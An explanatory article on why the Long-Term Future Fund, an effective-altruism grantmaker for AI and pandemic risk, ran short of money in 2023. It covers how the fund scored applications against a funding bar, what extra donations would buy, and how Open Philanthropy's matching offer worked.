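# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding shortage and the posts that explained it

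## The Long-Term Future Fund and why it ran short of money in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donations to make small grants from 2017 until August 2026. The grants were meant to reduce catastrophic risks, mainly from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and, to a smaller extent, pandemics. The fund was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money and time can do the most good. Its name comes from longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In July 2023 the fund had about one month's spending in reserve. Over the following months its staff explained why on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

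EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, began in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism and became a separate project in 2020. It also ran the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which paid for effective altruism community projects, and one fund each for animal welfare and global health. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee, reported in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) that the four funds together granted more than $35 million in 2022.

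Fund managers, most of them part-time, evaluated grant applications and decided them by vote. Asya Bergal had chaired the LTFF since February 2021. As chair, Bergal assigned applications, gave second opinions and set policy, working as a volunteer alongside a job at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the area. Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, joined as a volunteer manager in early 2022. By September 2023 Zhang was spending nearly all working hours on EA Funds, much of that on fundraising and public communication. Oliver Habryka, the longest-serving of the four, was one of the five volunteer managers the LTFF listed in December 2020. Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the discussion site LessWrong and started its own grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023.

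### Applicants, donors and other funders

The average grant was about $34,600, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Much of the money went to stipends that let one person spend some months doing research or retraining for it. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes grants and gives reasons for some of them, includes $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk research. It also includes $100,000 towards two years' work by Vanessa Kosoy on the mathematical theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A few grants were larger, such as $200,000 to three engineers building Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money.

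Applicants came mostly from within the effective altruism movement. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Parikh reported rough shares from about 200 answers on how people had heard of the fund. Between 50% and 60% had heard of it through the effective altruism community (the Forum, local groups, events or acquaintances), and another 10–15% through training and research programmes. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, also saw a bias in who got money. In a comment on Bergal's farewell post, she wrote that managers with little time relied on personal networks and so were less likely to notice promising people they did not already know of.

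Many individuals and a few institutions donated to the LTFF. Parikh noted that most of its money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy alone had supplied 40–45% of it in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist grantmaker, had also given the LTFF money to pass on.

EA Funds described itself as the largest funder of small projects in its areas. It based this on having made more than 300 grants under $300,000 in 2022, more than any other effective altruism funder "to our knowledge", but no post set out the comparison in detail. In the Ask Us Anything, Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many longtermist grants as the LTFF, each 10 to 20 times as large. Bergal, who worked at both, estimated the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and Open Philanthropy's applicants at around 10%. The LTFF also took applications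 on any relevant subject at any time, which larger funders mostly did not.

The LTFF provided a small share of AI safety funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates LTFF grants to AI safety for 2024 at $4 million, out of $5.4 million in total LTFF grants. It puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at $63.6 million and the whole field's at $111.2 million.

### Growth from 2020 to early 2023

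Until 2021 the fund ran three grant rounds a year. The round in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) was typical, with 13 grants totaling $488,350. Bergal's main change as chair was to replace the rounds with rolling applications, which anyone could submit at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal, writing as abergal (2023), credited the idea to Ozzie Gooen and guessed that it had brought in good projects that other funders never saw. The figures in the first three rows below come from the same post, and those in the last two are calculated from them by division.

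| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Grants as a share of applications | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications to the fund grew fourfold and its spending grew sevenfold. The average grant size hardly changed, so the rest of the increase came from approving about twice as large a share of applications. Zhang recalled in the Ask Us Anything that in 2021 and 2022, when money in the field was plentiful, the managers had tried to some degree to match Open Philanthropy's standard.

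Rolling applications also changed how spending related to income. In a funding round, managers can divide the money they have among the applications they have received. With rolling applications, they assess each one as it arrives against a funding bar, which is the average score it must exceed to be funded. Spending then rises with the number of good applications unless someone raises the bar.

Staff gave different totals for 2022, and the periods they cover also differ. Bergal's $9.1 million covers the twelve months from March 2022. In the Ask Us Anything, the managers reported about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million for 2022. The August fundraising appeal by Zhang and Parikh (posted as Linch, 2023) gives $12 million for the same year. The payout report by Bergal and colleagues counts $12.16 million paid out in 327 grants over sixteen months, from 1 January 2022 to 30 April 2023. If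 the fund had paid $12 million in 2022 alone, it would have paid only about $0.16 million in the first four months of 2023, yet by March it was spending about $1 million a month. The safer figure for 2022 is therefore $10 million, and the appeal's $12 million may be the sixteen-month total mislabelled as the 2022 total.

### Where the money went short

Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund held $992,870.53 on 3 July 2023, after spending an average of about $1 million a month from March to May. Parikh estimated from the preceding months that donations from the public were roughly $120,000 a month. The managers had already put on hold about 40% of the grants that met the bar for funding, choosing those with the lowest scores.

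Part of this gap predated 2023. According to a footnote in the appeal, EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, the LTFF received $7.4 million in donations in 2022. Even on the lower estimate of that year's grants, the fund gave away about $2.6 million more than it received. It could not have continued at that rate indefinitely, even if donations had held steady.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. It had financed the Future Fund, a grantmaker that started in 2022 and supported many of the same kinds of project as the LTFF. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year compared with what people in the field had expected. The collapse hurt the LTFF indirectly. Bergal wrote that it sent more applicants to the fund and made each decision harder, because rejected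 projects now had fewer other places to seek funding. Other longtermist organisations were also short of money and were asking the same donors for help.

The managers responded by raising the bar for funding at the end of 2022. If the new bar had applied earlier that year, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made by then, assuming that managers scored consistently over time. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) attributed this first rise to the loss of money across the field, and several later ones to the LTFF's own lack of cash. The bar was 2.9 in August 2023 and peaked around September.

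Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The managers thought the applications had also improved, but that judgement is harder to check because the managers were both scoring the applications and asking for donations. Habryka called the projects then waiting for money among the best opportunities of Habryka's time as a grantmaker. This testimony deserves some weight because Habryka was also open about having doubts about the fund's future and was unsure of the value of raising more than about $2 million.

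One source of those projects was SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Habryka said in the appeal that many of its participants were asking for money to continue research they had begun there, and that their applications were urgent and better than usual. The LTFF had given the programme $316,000 in June 2022, so part of the demand it could not meet in 2023 came from people it had helped to train.

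The explanation for falling donations was weaker. Parikh thought some of the decline reflected poor returns on cryptocurrency and technology shares, in which many of the movement's donors presumably held their wealth. The appeal repeated this as "our guess" and gave more weight to FTX. Neither post gave figures on which donors had stopped giving, or why. The managers were badly placed to know. Zhang admitted in the Ask Us Anything that in some cases they did not know who the donors were, and that until recently nobody had offered to talk to the largest ones. Parikh estimated that EA Funds spent roughly 100 times as much time evaluating and ranking grants as fundraising. Neglect of donors may therefore have reduced donations as much as the markets did, though nobody measured either effect.

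The last cause was Open Philanthropy's decision to change how it supported the LTFF. It had given fixed grants, which the managers could count on in advance. In August 2023 it replaced them with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, as part of a plan to make the two organisations more independent of each other. From then on, every $1 drop in public donations would cost the fund $3, up to the limit of the match.

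The shortage was uneven. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its total giving, but its AI teams were short of staff, with one person working full-time on grants for technical AI safety. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could have handled the LTFF's applicants if they had all applied there. Two new small funders, Lightspeed Grants and the regranting site Manifund, had about $5 million and $2 million respectively, but Lightspeed received some 600 applications. The shortage was worst for grants of a few tens of thousands of dollars each, where somebody had to read hundreds of proposals to choose among them.

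The shortage sharply reduced the LTFF's grantmaking. From May 2023 to March 2024 it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants, a little under $500,000 a month, compared with about $760,000 a month over the previous sixteen months. Its acceptance rate, counting applications it rejected at first glance, fell from 37.4% to 19.3%.

### The posts of 2023

- **2 August:** Bergal's reflections on chairing the fund, with an account of its failings and news of Bergal's departure by October.
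- **2 August:** Parikh's organisational update on the separation from Open Philanthropy and the matching offer.
- **About 10 August:** the Long-Term Future Fund's post on marginal grants, meaning those it would make only if it received somewhat more money. The copy on LessWrong bears the date 11 August.
- **29 August:** the EA Funds appeal for the LTFF and the EAIF.
- **30 August:** the Ask Us Anything, in which Linch and colleagues answered questions into September.
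- **5 October:** an advertisement for a full-time chair, Linch, calebp and abergal (2023), in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*.
- **15 November:** a follow-up on marginal grants, with lightly fictionalised examples of applications that had narrowly missed the bar.

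## How the fund scored applications and what an extra dollar would have paid for

An extra donation to the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid for applications just below the funding bar, because the managers would have funded the stronger ones anyway. Zhang and Parikh wrote the fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants to describe those applications to donors, who may imagine that their money pays for a charity's average or best project.

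### Scores and the funding bar

Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded the bar. In the Ask Us Anything by Linch and colleagues, one manager said that two or three people usually scored an application, with more for large grants and close calls. Another said that for most grants at the time, one person evaluated the application and the chair then did a quick check.

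The bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared. An application averaging 2.7 would therefore have passed in June 2023 but failed in August.

A commenter asked what a score of zero meant. A manager replied that, in principle, it meant making the grant was equivalent to burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do more harm than good even if it cost nothing. In practice, managers differed in how they scored mildly worrying projects. The one who replied gave them a low but positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. A second manager gave them a negative score and offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

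These habits could decide whether an application passed. Suppose two managers give an application 4 and a third suspects it is slightly harmful. If the third gives it 1, the average is 3.0 and it passes a bar of 2.9, but if he or she gives it −1 and does not withdraw the score, the average is 2.3 and it fails. The fund had briefly tried weighted voting, but the second manager could not remember why it had stopped.

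In the Ask Us Anything, managers also said they disagreed about how to weigh a large possible benefit against a large possible harm, and about applicants who asked for unusually high stipends. Some managers would fund research they found unconvincing if the applicant had a good record or strong endorsements, while others gave such evidence less weight.

### From scores to budgets

To work out what different sums would buy, Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score, then added up their costs from the top down to see how low the bar could go for any given budget. Parikh grouped the applications by the budget needed to reach them, and the two authors picked some at random from each group. Zhang altered and merged these into fictional but representative grants.

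Each row below lists examples of what the fund could add if it had that much to spend over six months.

| Budget | Bar | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year investigating how advanced AI models fail; $4,000 for an expert to work with a biosecurity team for three weeks |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
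| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate the "Most Important Century" blog series into Spanish |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a PhD graduate to try a new research area after an earlier grant had produced no substantial results; $10,000 for a project management workshop |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $12,000 towards a master's degree in philosophy; $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly useful |

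The budgets are cumulative. If the fund raised $1.2 million, it would pay for everything in the first two groups. The remaining $200,000 would go to a small part of the $5 million group, and the last two groups would get nothing.

This example was close to the fund's real position. In August 2023 it had about $1 million in reserves and firm pledges, so new donations would mostly have paid for projects in the $5 million group. The fund's target for the next six months was also $5 million.

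The authors did not consider the smallest budget, $100,000, realistic. They expected that with so little money, many managers would quit and the rest would spend their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the fund might have sought out projects itself instead of funding the weakest applications. The $7.5 million budget matched a bar the fund had actually used, but before November 2022 the fund had never spent that much in six months, because fewer applications had cleared the bar. The fund would not support projects that the managers expected to do net harm, whatever its budget.

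Zhang and Parikh told donors not to give if they thought another organisation would use extra money sufficiently better. How much better depended on what the donor thought would otherwise happen to Open Philanthropy's matching money. A donor who thought it would otherwise do no good should count each $1 given as $3 of grants, so should give elsewhere only if the alternative was more than three times as good. A donor who thought Open Philanthropy would spend it equally well anyway should give to any better alternative.

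### The typical borderline applicant

Zhang also described the applications that the managers found hardest to decide. A typical applicant had recently graduated, or was about to graduate, from an Ivy League or comparable university. They wanted money for independent research, and perhaps had a well-known mentor who was excited about the project when the fund's managers were not. Other applicants wanted to take a course on AI safety, or to read and think about which catastrophic risks mattered most before choosing a career.

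Such applicants usually showed some commitment, for instance by taking part in a local effective altruism group, and had above-average but not exceptional ability. Zhang looked for a stronger record, signs of unusual talent or more evidence of dedication. Signs of dishonesty or a tendency to take risky action without consulting others counted against them.

In the Ask Us Anything, another manager explained why the fund would consider people like this. For many grants near the long-run margin, the main expected benefit was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work done during the grant.

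Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score between just over 2.0 and a little under 2.5, so it would have been funded before November 2022 but not afterwards. By that estimate, the median applicant was more than 0.4 points below the current bar, although Zhang presented these applicants as close to it. The first extra donations in August 2023 would have gone to stronger applicants.

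### The policy on saving

The bar moved so much partly because the fund did not save from one year to the next, though it would spread an unexpectedly large donation in August over the following months. After a windfall, it would look for more applications and lower the bar. When donations fell, it would raise the bar or send applicants to other funders.

Zhang and Parikh gave several reasons. The managers were not experts on when longtermist money would do the most good, and donors could decide that themselves by choosing when to give. Donors could also invest more aggressively than the fund, which kept its unspent money in bank accounts, and they had complained in the past when funds were slow to pay out. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants over decades.

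The argument is reasonable for investment returns but does less to address the downside for applicants, whose chances depended heavily on when they applied. The authors said they were willing to reconsider the policy if donors had strong views.

### How reliable the budget groups were

The ranking relied on the managers' scores. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the bar, rather than how much good it would do per dollar, and they stopped scoring carefully once an application was clearly above or below the bar. Since the bar had been 2.5 for most of the six months that Parikh ranked, the scores were probably most accurate near the lower edge of the $5 million group. The division between the $100,000 and $1 million groups is less reliable because all the applications in them were clear acceptances.

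The short descriptions also left out most of what the managers knew about the applicants. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that an applicant's quality and fit with the project strongly affected the decision. Readers therefore could not tell why one research stipend was in a higher group than another. For the same reason, Zhang and Parikh advised applicants not to copy the projects in the higher groups.

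A commenter objected that the authors had given every grant the same chance of being chosen as an example, whatever its size, when donors should care about what each dollar achieves. The commenter calculated that 5% of the fund's grants were below about $2,000 and 5% were above about $169,000, so a handful of examples could easily over-represent small grants. Making each grant's chance of selection proportional to its size would solve this. The objection was accepted in the reply.

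Nineteen of the twenty examples have a total price. These average about $37,000, close to the fund's actual average, but the seven that cost $50,000 or more account for 73% of the money. A donor who counted every example equally would give too much weight to translations and travel, and too little to long research stipends.

The ranking also did not reflect later decisions about which subjects to fund. In the Ask Us Anything, one manager mentioned that the fund had recently decided to direct almost all of its limited money to alignment research. While that policy lasted, an extra dollar was less likely to pay for a biosecurity conference or a translation than the August post implied.

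### Two later lists of near misses

The August post was popular, and the EA Forum's staff featured it. One donor had been thinking of giving elsewhere because they knew little about the fund's processes, but now expected to keep supporting the LTFF. Parikh later thought the post had probably influenced the Forum's decision to hold a week of posts about what charities would do with extra money.

By November 2023 the managers had a better idea of how much they could spend each month, so they no longer needed to cover such a wide range of budgets. Parikh and Zhang published ten fictional grants based on the most promising applications that the fund had rejected for lack of money in about the previous three months. These included $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to move into AI safety, and $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia could cope after a nuclear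 war in the northern hemisphere. These examples were better evidence of what extra donations would buy, because they were based on real decisions near the current funding bar rather than on scores far from it.

Parikh worried that the list might discourage good applicants but thought it better to be open. The worry had some basis, since a software developer had commented that the August post made funding their own work seem like a worse idea, and that perhaps they should earn money to donate instead. When a commenter on the November list suggested adding some grants that had narrowly succeeded, the reply was that these would look much the same, since quality did not drop sharply at the bar. For donors, this suggests that the next grants the fund could have made would have been nearly as good as the last ones it did make.

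Another commenter asked whether the fund ever offered applicants less than they had requested, so that an application that narrowly missed the bar could become worth funding. The answer was that it did so fairly regularly, but that many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive.

The Long-Term Future Fund had published a third list, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, by 4 December 2024. Its nine fictionalised cases ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. Several applicants had impressive records. One, a lawyer who had advised international bodies, wanted $25,000 to finish a book on governing AI. These records do not prove that standards had risen since August 2023, because the earlier post said so little about its applicants.

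A commenter complained that the new list did not show which applications had passed. Its introduction described them as narrowly accepted or rejected, but its closing lines placed them all "at or just below" the bar. The August post required a score above the bar, so that would mean the fund had rejected all nine. Without knowing which had passed, applicants could not use the list to see where the bar was.

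### Were the marginal grants good?

In the Ask Us Anything, Zhang guessed that the LTFF's marginal grants had at least as much expected long-term benefit per dollar as those of any other fairly large longtermist funder. Zhang warned that this comparison was not rigorous, and thought a more competent field would have had detailed estimates of the value of different grants.

Zhang's case for the LTFF was strongest in comparison with Open Philanthropy, and it depended on the shortage. Lack of money had pushed the LTFF's bar above Open Philanthropy's, especially after June 2023, so the weakest grants the LTFF still made were better than Open Philanthropy's weakest. Zhang expected the two bars to be similar again by about October if fundraising went well, so donations would have reduced the LTFF's advantage. Zhang was also comparing the LTFF only with the grants Open Philanthropy was making at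 the time, and was unsure how much good the last dollar of Open Philanthropy's much larger reserves would eventually do.

Zhang thought that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made more bad grants than the LTFF, and saw no evidence that it made enough outstanding ones to compensate. Zhang had the same criticism of the FTX-financed Future Fund, which had tried to spend a lot of money quickly, and thought it was too early to judge Lightspeed Grants and Manifund.

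Zhang cited as weak evidence for this view that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the LTFF money to pass on, while the LTFF had apparently never done the same for another funder. Zhang conceded that the LTFF's managers might just have been less humble. No other institution had offered to cover the fund's shortfall, which Zhang counted as weak evidence against it.

Zhang also cited *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, which Zhang had written earlier. It describes donors who funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would fund them too, but more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project. These cases give donors a good reason to check with other funders, but they support Zhang's ranking only if the LTFF was right to reject those projects.

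Lawrence Chan, who evaluated a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, said in EA Funds' fundraising appeal that he wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. That share is close to the fund's acceptance rate when its bar was lower. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 50% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, excluding those it rejected at first glance.

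The main outside assessment came from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where to give. Its researchers made the LTFF one of their top-rated funds in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). They found that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. Its need for money also made donations more likely to be cost-effective, and the researchers knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks. They wanted the fund to record its reasons for grants more fully and reply to applicants faster. They attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with the growth in applications.

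They could not choose between the LTFF and the Longtermism Fund, later renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the philanthropic adviser Longview ran. They recommended both and planned to split their own catastrophic risk fund equally between the two. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, found less room for improvement in Longview's process, but did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. Longview made fewer, larger grants and spent more time on each. Donations to the LTFF were more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would fund. The LTFF also used a numerical bar to keep its decisions consistent, whereas Longview ranked its options informally.

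Giving What We Can's evaluation was brief, averaging about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. Townsend acknowledged that the researchers lacked deep expertise in the subject and that experts often disagreed about whether a grant in this field was helpful or harmful. Giving What We Can also had conflicts of interest. It had started Longview's fund and written the fund's public reports, and it belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, as both Longview and EA Funds.

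Giving What We Can had recommended the LTFF after judging it only against other options for reducing catastrophic risks, and the only one of those it had evaluated was Longview's fund. One donor misread the recommendation as meaning that the LTFF was about as thoroughly vetted as GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities using far better data. An LTFF manager agreed that the fund's analysis did not approach GiveWell's standard, and noted that GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million.

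Evidence of what past grants had achieved would have settled the question, but a commenter on Giving What We Can's announcement pointed out that the LTFF published its reasons for only a small minority of grants and hardly ever evaluated the results afterwards. The case for its marginal grants therefore rested almost entirely on predictions, most of them by people who worked for the fund.

Giving What We Can kept directing money to the LTFF until 2026, when both of the funds it had recommended were closing. It decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it could not apply its verdict on the LTFF to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had a new team and a different scope.

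## The fundraising appeal and the separation from Open Philanthropy

In its August 2023 appeal, EA Funds reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the money donated to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and 84% of that donated to the EA Infrastructure Fund. These shares come to roughly $3 million and $8.4 million. EA Funds asked the public to replace some of this support when both funds were already short of money.

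### Shared money and staff

Before the match, Open Philanthropy gave its support as fixed grants. It committed $7.783 million over two years for both funds to pass on to applicants, and gave $3.15 million in a second pair of grants for regranting and operating expenses. In the year before August 2023, it paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

The two organisations also shared staff. Bergal took the job at Open Philanthropy two months after becoming the LTFF's chair. Max Daniel, who had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both worked there under Claire Zabel, who ran its longtermist community-building grants. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that EA Funds belonged to, and met Parikh regularly to advise on strategy and day-to-day problems.

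None of this gave Open Philanthropy formal control over grants. In the organisational update, posted as calebp, Parikh wrote that Open Philanthropy's money came with few restrictions and that its staff, apart from Bergal and Daniel, saw little of what the funds did. Parikh did describe a less direct influence, since some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee who assessed EA Funds considered necessary.

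### Reasons for separating

Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh with proposals early in 2023. After the FTX Future Fund closed, both sides had become more interested in having a second grantmaker that was visibly independent. Parikh hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also pursue work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Open Philanthropy wanted some protection against its blind spots and damage to its reputation from EA Funds' actions.

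Bergal and Daniel would therefore step down as chairs, and Parikh would meet a different board member instead of Zabel. The separation was partial. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, pointed out that the new rule applied only to chairs, so an Open Philanthropy employee could still be an ordinary fund manager.

EA Funds also did not expect its grants to change much. In a footnote to the appeal, it predicted no substantial shift in worldview, only a lower risk of repeating Open Philanthropy's mistakes. When a commenter asked how the separation would produce more diverse perspectives, Parikh first replied that there were no explicit plans for that. Parikh withdrew that statement after the commenter noted that the announcement had listed diversity as a benefit.

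Open Philanthropy intended the 2:1 match to give EA Funds time to find other donors. The match ran for six months from 2 August and was capped at $3.5 million per fund. Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel explained that matching such donors might make the funds dependent on another large funder.

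Zabel also wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting, and that donors should not necessarily read it as "a strong endorsement of the Funds". Zabel did give the funds some credit for having reasonable processes and for finding projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across itself but often thought valuable.

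Michael St Jules, a commenter on the appeal, suspected that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing as a funder. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants so far that about half of its earlier ones would not have met it, and St Jules thought the LTFF might not meet it either. On this reading, the match resembled the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice work. Parikh had argued instead that past grants and the offer of a match were evidence that Open Philanthropy valued donations to the funds above its alternatives. Zabel's statement supports a position between the two, that Open Philanthropy thought well enough of the funds to help them through a transition but wanted other people to decide how much they should receive.

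### The sum for six months

Zhang and Parikh calculated what the LTFF needed as follows.

| Item | Six months |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of operating costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total needed** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |
| Extra donations requested | $2.0 million |
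| Match on the first $1.05 million of them | $2.1 million |

Open Philanthropy would contribute its full $3.5 million if donors gave $1.75 million. The expected $0.7 million in donations would count toward that $1.75 million, so only another $1.05 million could be matched. The remaining $0.95 million or so would have to come from unmatched donations.

Four weeks earlier, Parikh had asked for about $1.27 million in extra donations. Parikh started from $6 million, subtracted $2.16 million for expected donations and their match, and divided the remaining $3.84 million by three, as though Open Philanthropy would match every extra dollar. Total donations would then have been about $2 million and the match $4 million, $0.5 million over the ceiling. Parikh had also left out the $0.2 million for operating costs. Adding both amounts to $1.27 million gives almost exactly the $2 million in the later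 appeal, so the fund's needs had not grown.

The EAIF needed $5 million, including $0.2 million for its own costs, and expected $1.2 million with the match. It asked for another $1.3 million, all of which would fall under the ceiling.

The fundraising totals were calculated from monthly targets that were themselves uncertain. The LTFF's $1 million came from Bergal's estimate of the right funding bar, given the money available across the field. The EAIF's $800,000 was the part of its past spending that staff believed would have met Open Philanthropy's standard for community-building grants, even though the funds were seeking independence from that donor. Staff based this figure on brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not confirmed that it agreed.

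EA Funds had spent about $700,000 on operating costs over the previous year, and Zhang expected about $800,000 a year from then on. Between 60% and 80% of the past year's spending had gone to Effective Ventures for payments, legal work and similar services. Staff were considering taking 3–6% of donations to cover operating costs. Previously, all donations from the public had gone to grantees.

### What a matched dollar was worth

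Under fixed grants, donors could not be sure that their gifts increased the LTFF's funding. If the public gave $1 more, Open Philanthropy might give $1 less and spend it on its other projects, which the donor would then have funded without choosing them. EA Funds gave this problem, called fungibility, as one reason for preferring the match, under which Open Philanthropy gave more when the public gave more.

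Fixed grants had also affected which applications the managers considered. One manager explained in the Ask Us Anything by Linch and colleagues that Open Philanthropy had not wanted to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF. The managers had therefore evaluated fewer organisations that Open Philanthropy already funded. The manager hoped the match would end this problem.

The match did not make a donation three times as valuable, however. Zhang was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would withhold the money if the public did not give, according to a comment the Long-Term Future Fund posted on its Manifund fundraising page. But the money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermist grants, and Zabel had said that it would probably go to other such grants if the funds did not claim it.

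Suppose a donor thinks $1 of those other grants does *v* times as much good as $1 at the LTFF. Giving $1 adds $3 to the LTFF and takes $2 from the other grants, so the gift is worth

3 − 2*v*

times its face value. Zhang worked through two cases. A donor who rated Open Philanthropy's grants at 10% of the LTFF's value per dollar should count each $1 as $2.80, and one who rated them at 90% should count it as $1.20. Both results fall between the three and one implied by the August post on marginal grants. For a donor who thought Open Philanthropy's grants better than the LTFF's, the match was a reason to give less, and if *v* was above 1.5 the gift did net harm.

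Zhang believed that the LTFF's weakest grants were better than Open Philanthropy's at the time, which puts *v* below one, but nobody estimated how far below. Zhang also thought donors should not rely on this calculation alone. Two funders who each prefer their own grants, but know each other well and cooperate elsewhere, can usually find a better arrangement than trying to get each other's money.

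The formula also holds only if some of the match would otherwise have gone unclaimed. If later donors would have claimed all of it, an early gift made Open Philanthropy pay sooner but not more. Donors exhausted the LTFF's match about six weeks before the deadline, so some gifts to the LTFF were probably worth little more than their face value. The EAIF was still far below its ceiling at the start of January 2024, so a gift there was much more likely to bring in money that the fund would not otherwise have received.

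### Disputes over the appeal

In the Ask Us Anything, a questioner asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the waiting projects itself, since Habryka had called them some of the best opportunities in years and the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that the two funders often disagreed and that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff. Habryka guessed that its longtermist community-building team made 350–450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time employees. The LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half. If the LTFF's applicants had gone to Open Philanthropy, Habryka expected many of them to wait for months or be advised to apply to the LTFF.

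Bergal noted that few people applied to both funders, and that the projects Habryka had in mind were probably in technical AI safety, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application process at the time. Sharing a chair had helped less than outsiders might expect, because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every application the LTFF could not afford to fund. The two funders were working out a way for Open Philanthropy to look at such applications without having to assess them all.

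Lack of staff is a good explanation for why Open Philanthropy did not take over the applicants one by one. It could still have given the LTFF a larger grant, which Habryka saw as the only way for Open Philanthropy to fund these projects. But that would have restored the LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy, which both organisations wanted to end, so the separation hurt some promising applicants.

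Donors also asked how urgent the appeal was. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the funds as $140 three months later, or about $350 six months later, after the match had ended. Most of the six-month figure came from the match, which turned $100 given in August into $300. Parikh was therefore treating $300 in August as equal to $350 six months later, a premium of 17%. The three-month figure compared two matched gifts, so its 40% premium was entirely for speed.

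Tyler Maule, a donor, found the 40% figure implausible. He argued that if it were right, the fund should borrow against its December donations, or pay grantees half at once and half later. He offered to donate immediately if EA Funds would pass 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Eth answered that extra money would pay for more grants, not larger ones, and that delaying payments caused many problems. Zhang welcomed Maule's offer as a fallback but said the forecast of large December donations assumed that donors would respond to appeals. If this appeal failed, the forecast that borrowing relied on would also look doubtful.

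If the fund had waited until November to ask, Zhang would have preferred an extra $10,000 in August to $20,000 in December. Asking early had made that situation less likely, and Zhang admitted to being confused about the right ratio. The case for urgency was therefore strongest for the first donors and weakened as others gave. Habryka also favoured giving in August, expecting larger funders to step in by December.

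Habryka could vouch for grants that would cost about $1.3 million, or $430,000 before matching. Habryka had doubts about raising more than $2 million, partly because the fund had too few staff and replied too slowly to make good use of much more. Chan thought the fund could use another $2–3 million. Neither of these first-hand judgements supports the full $6.2 million target, which rested on Bergal's estimate of the right funding bar.

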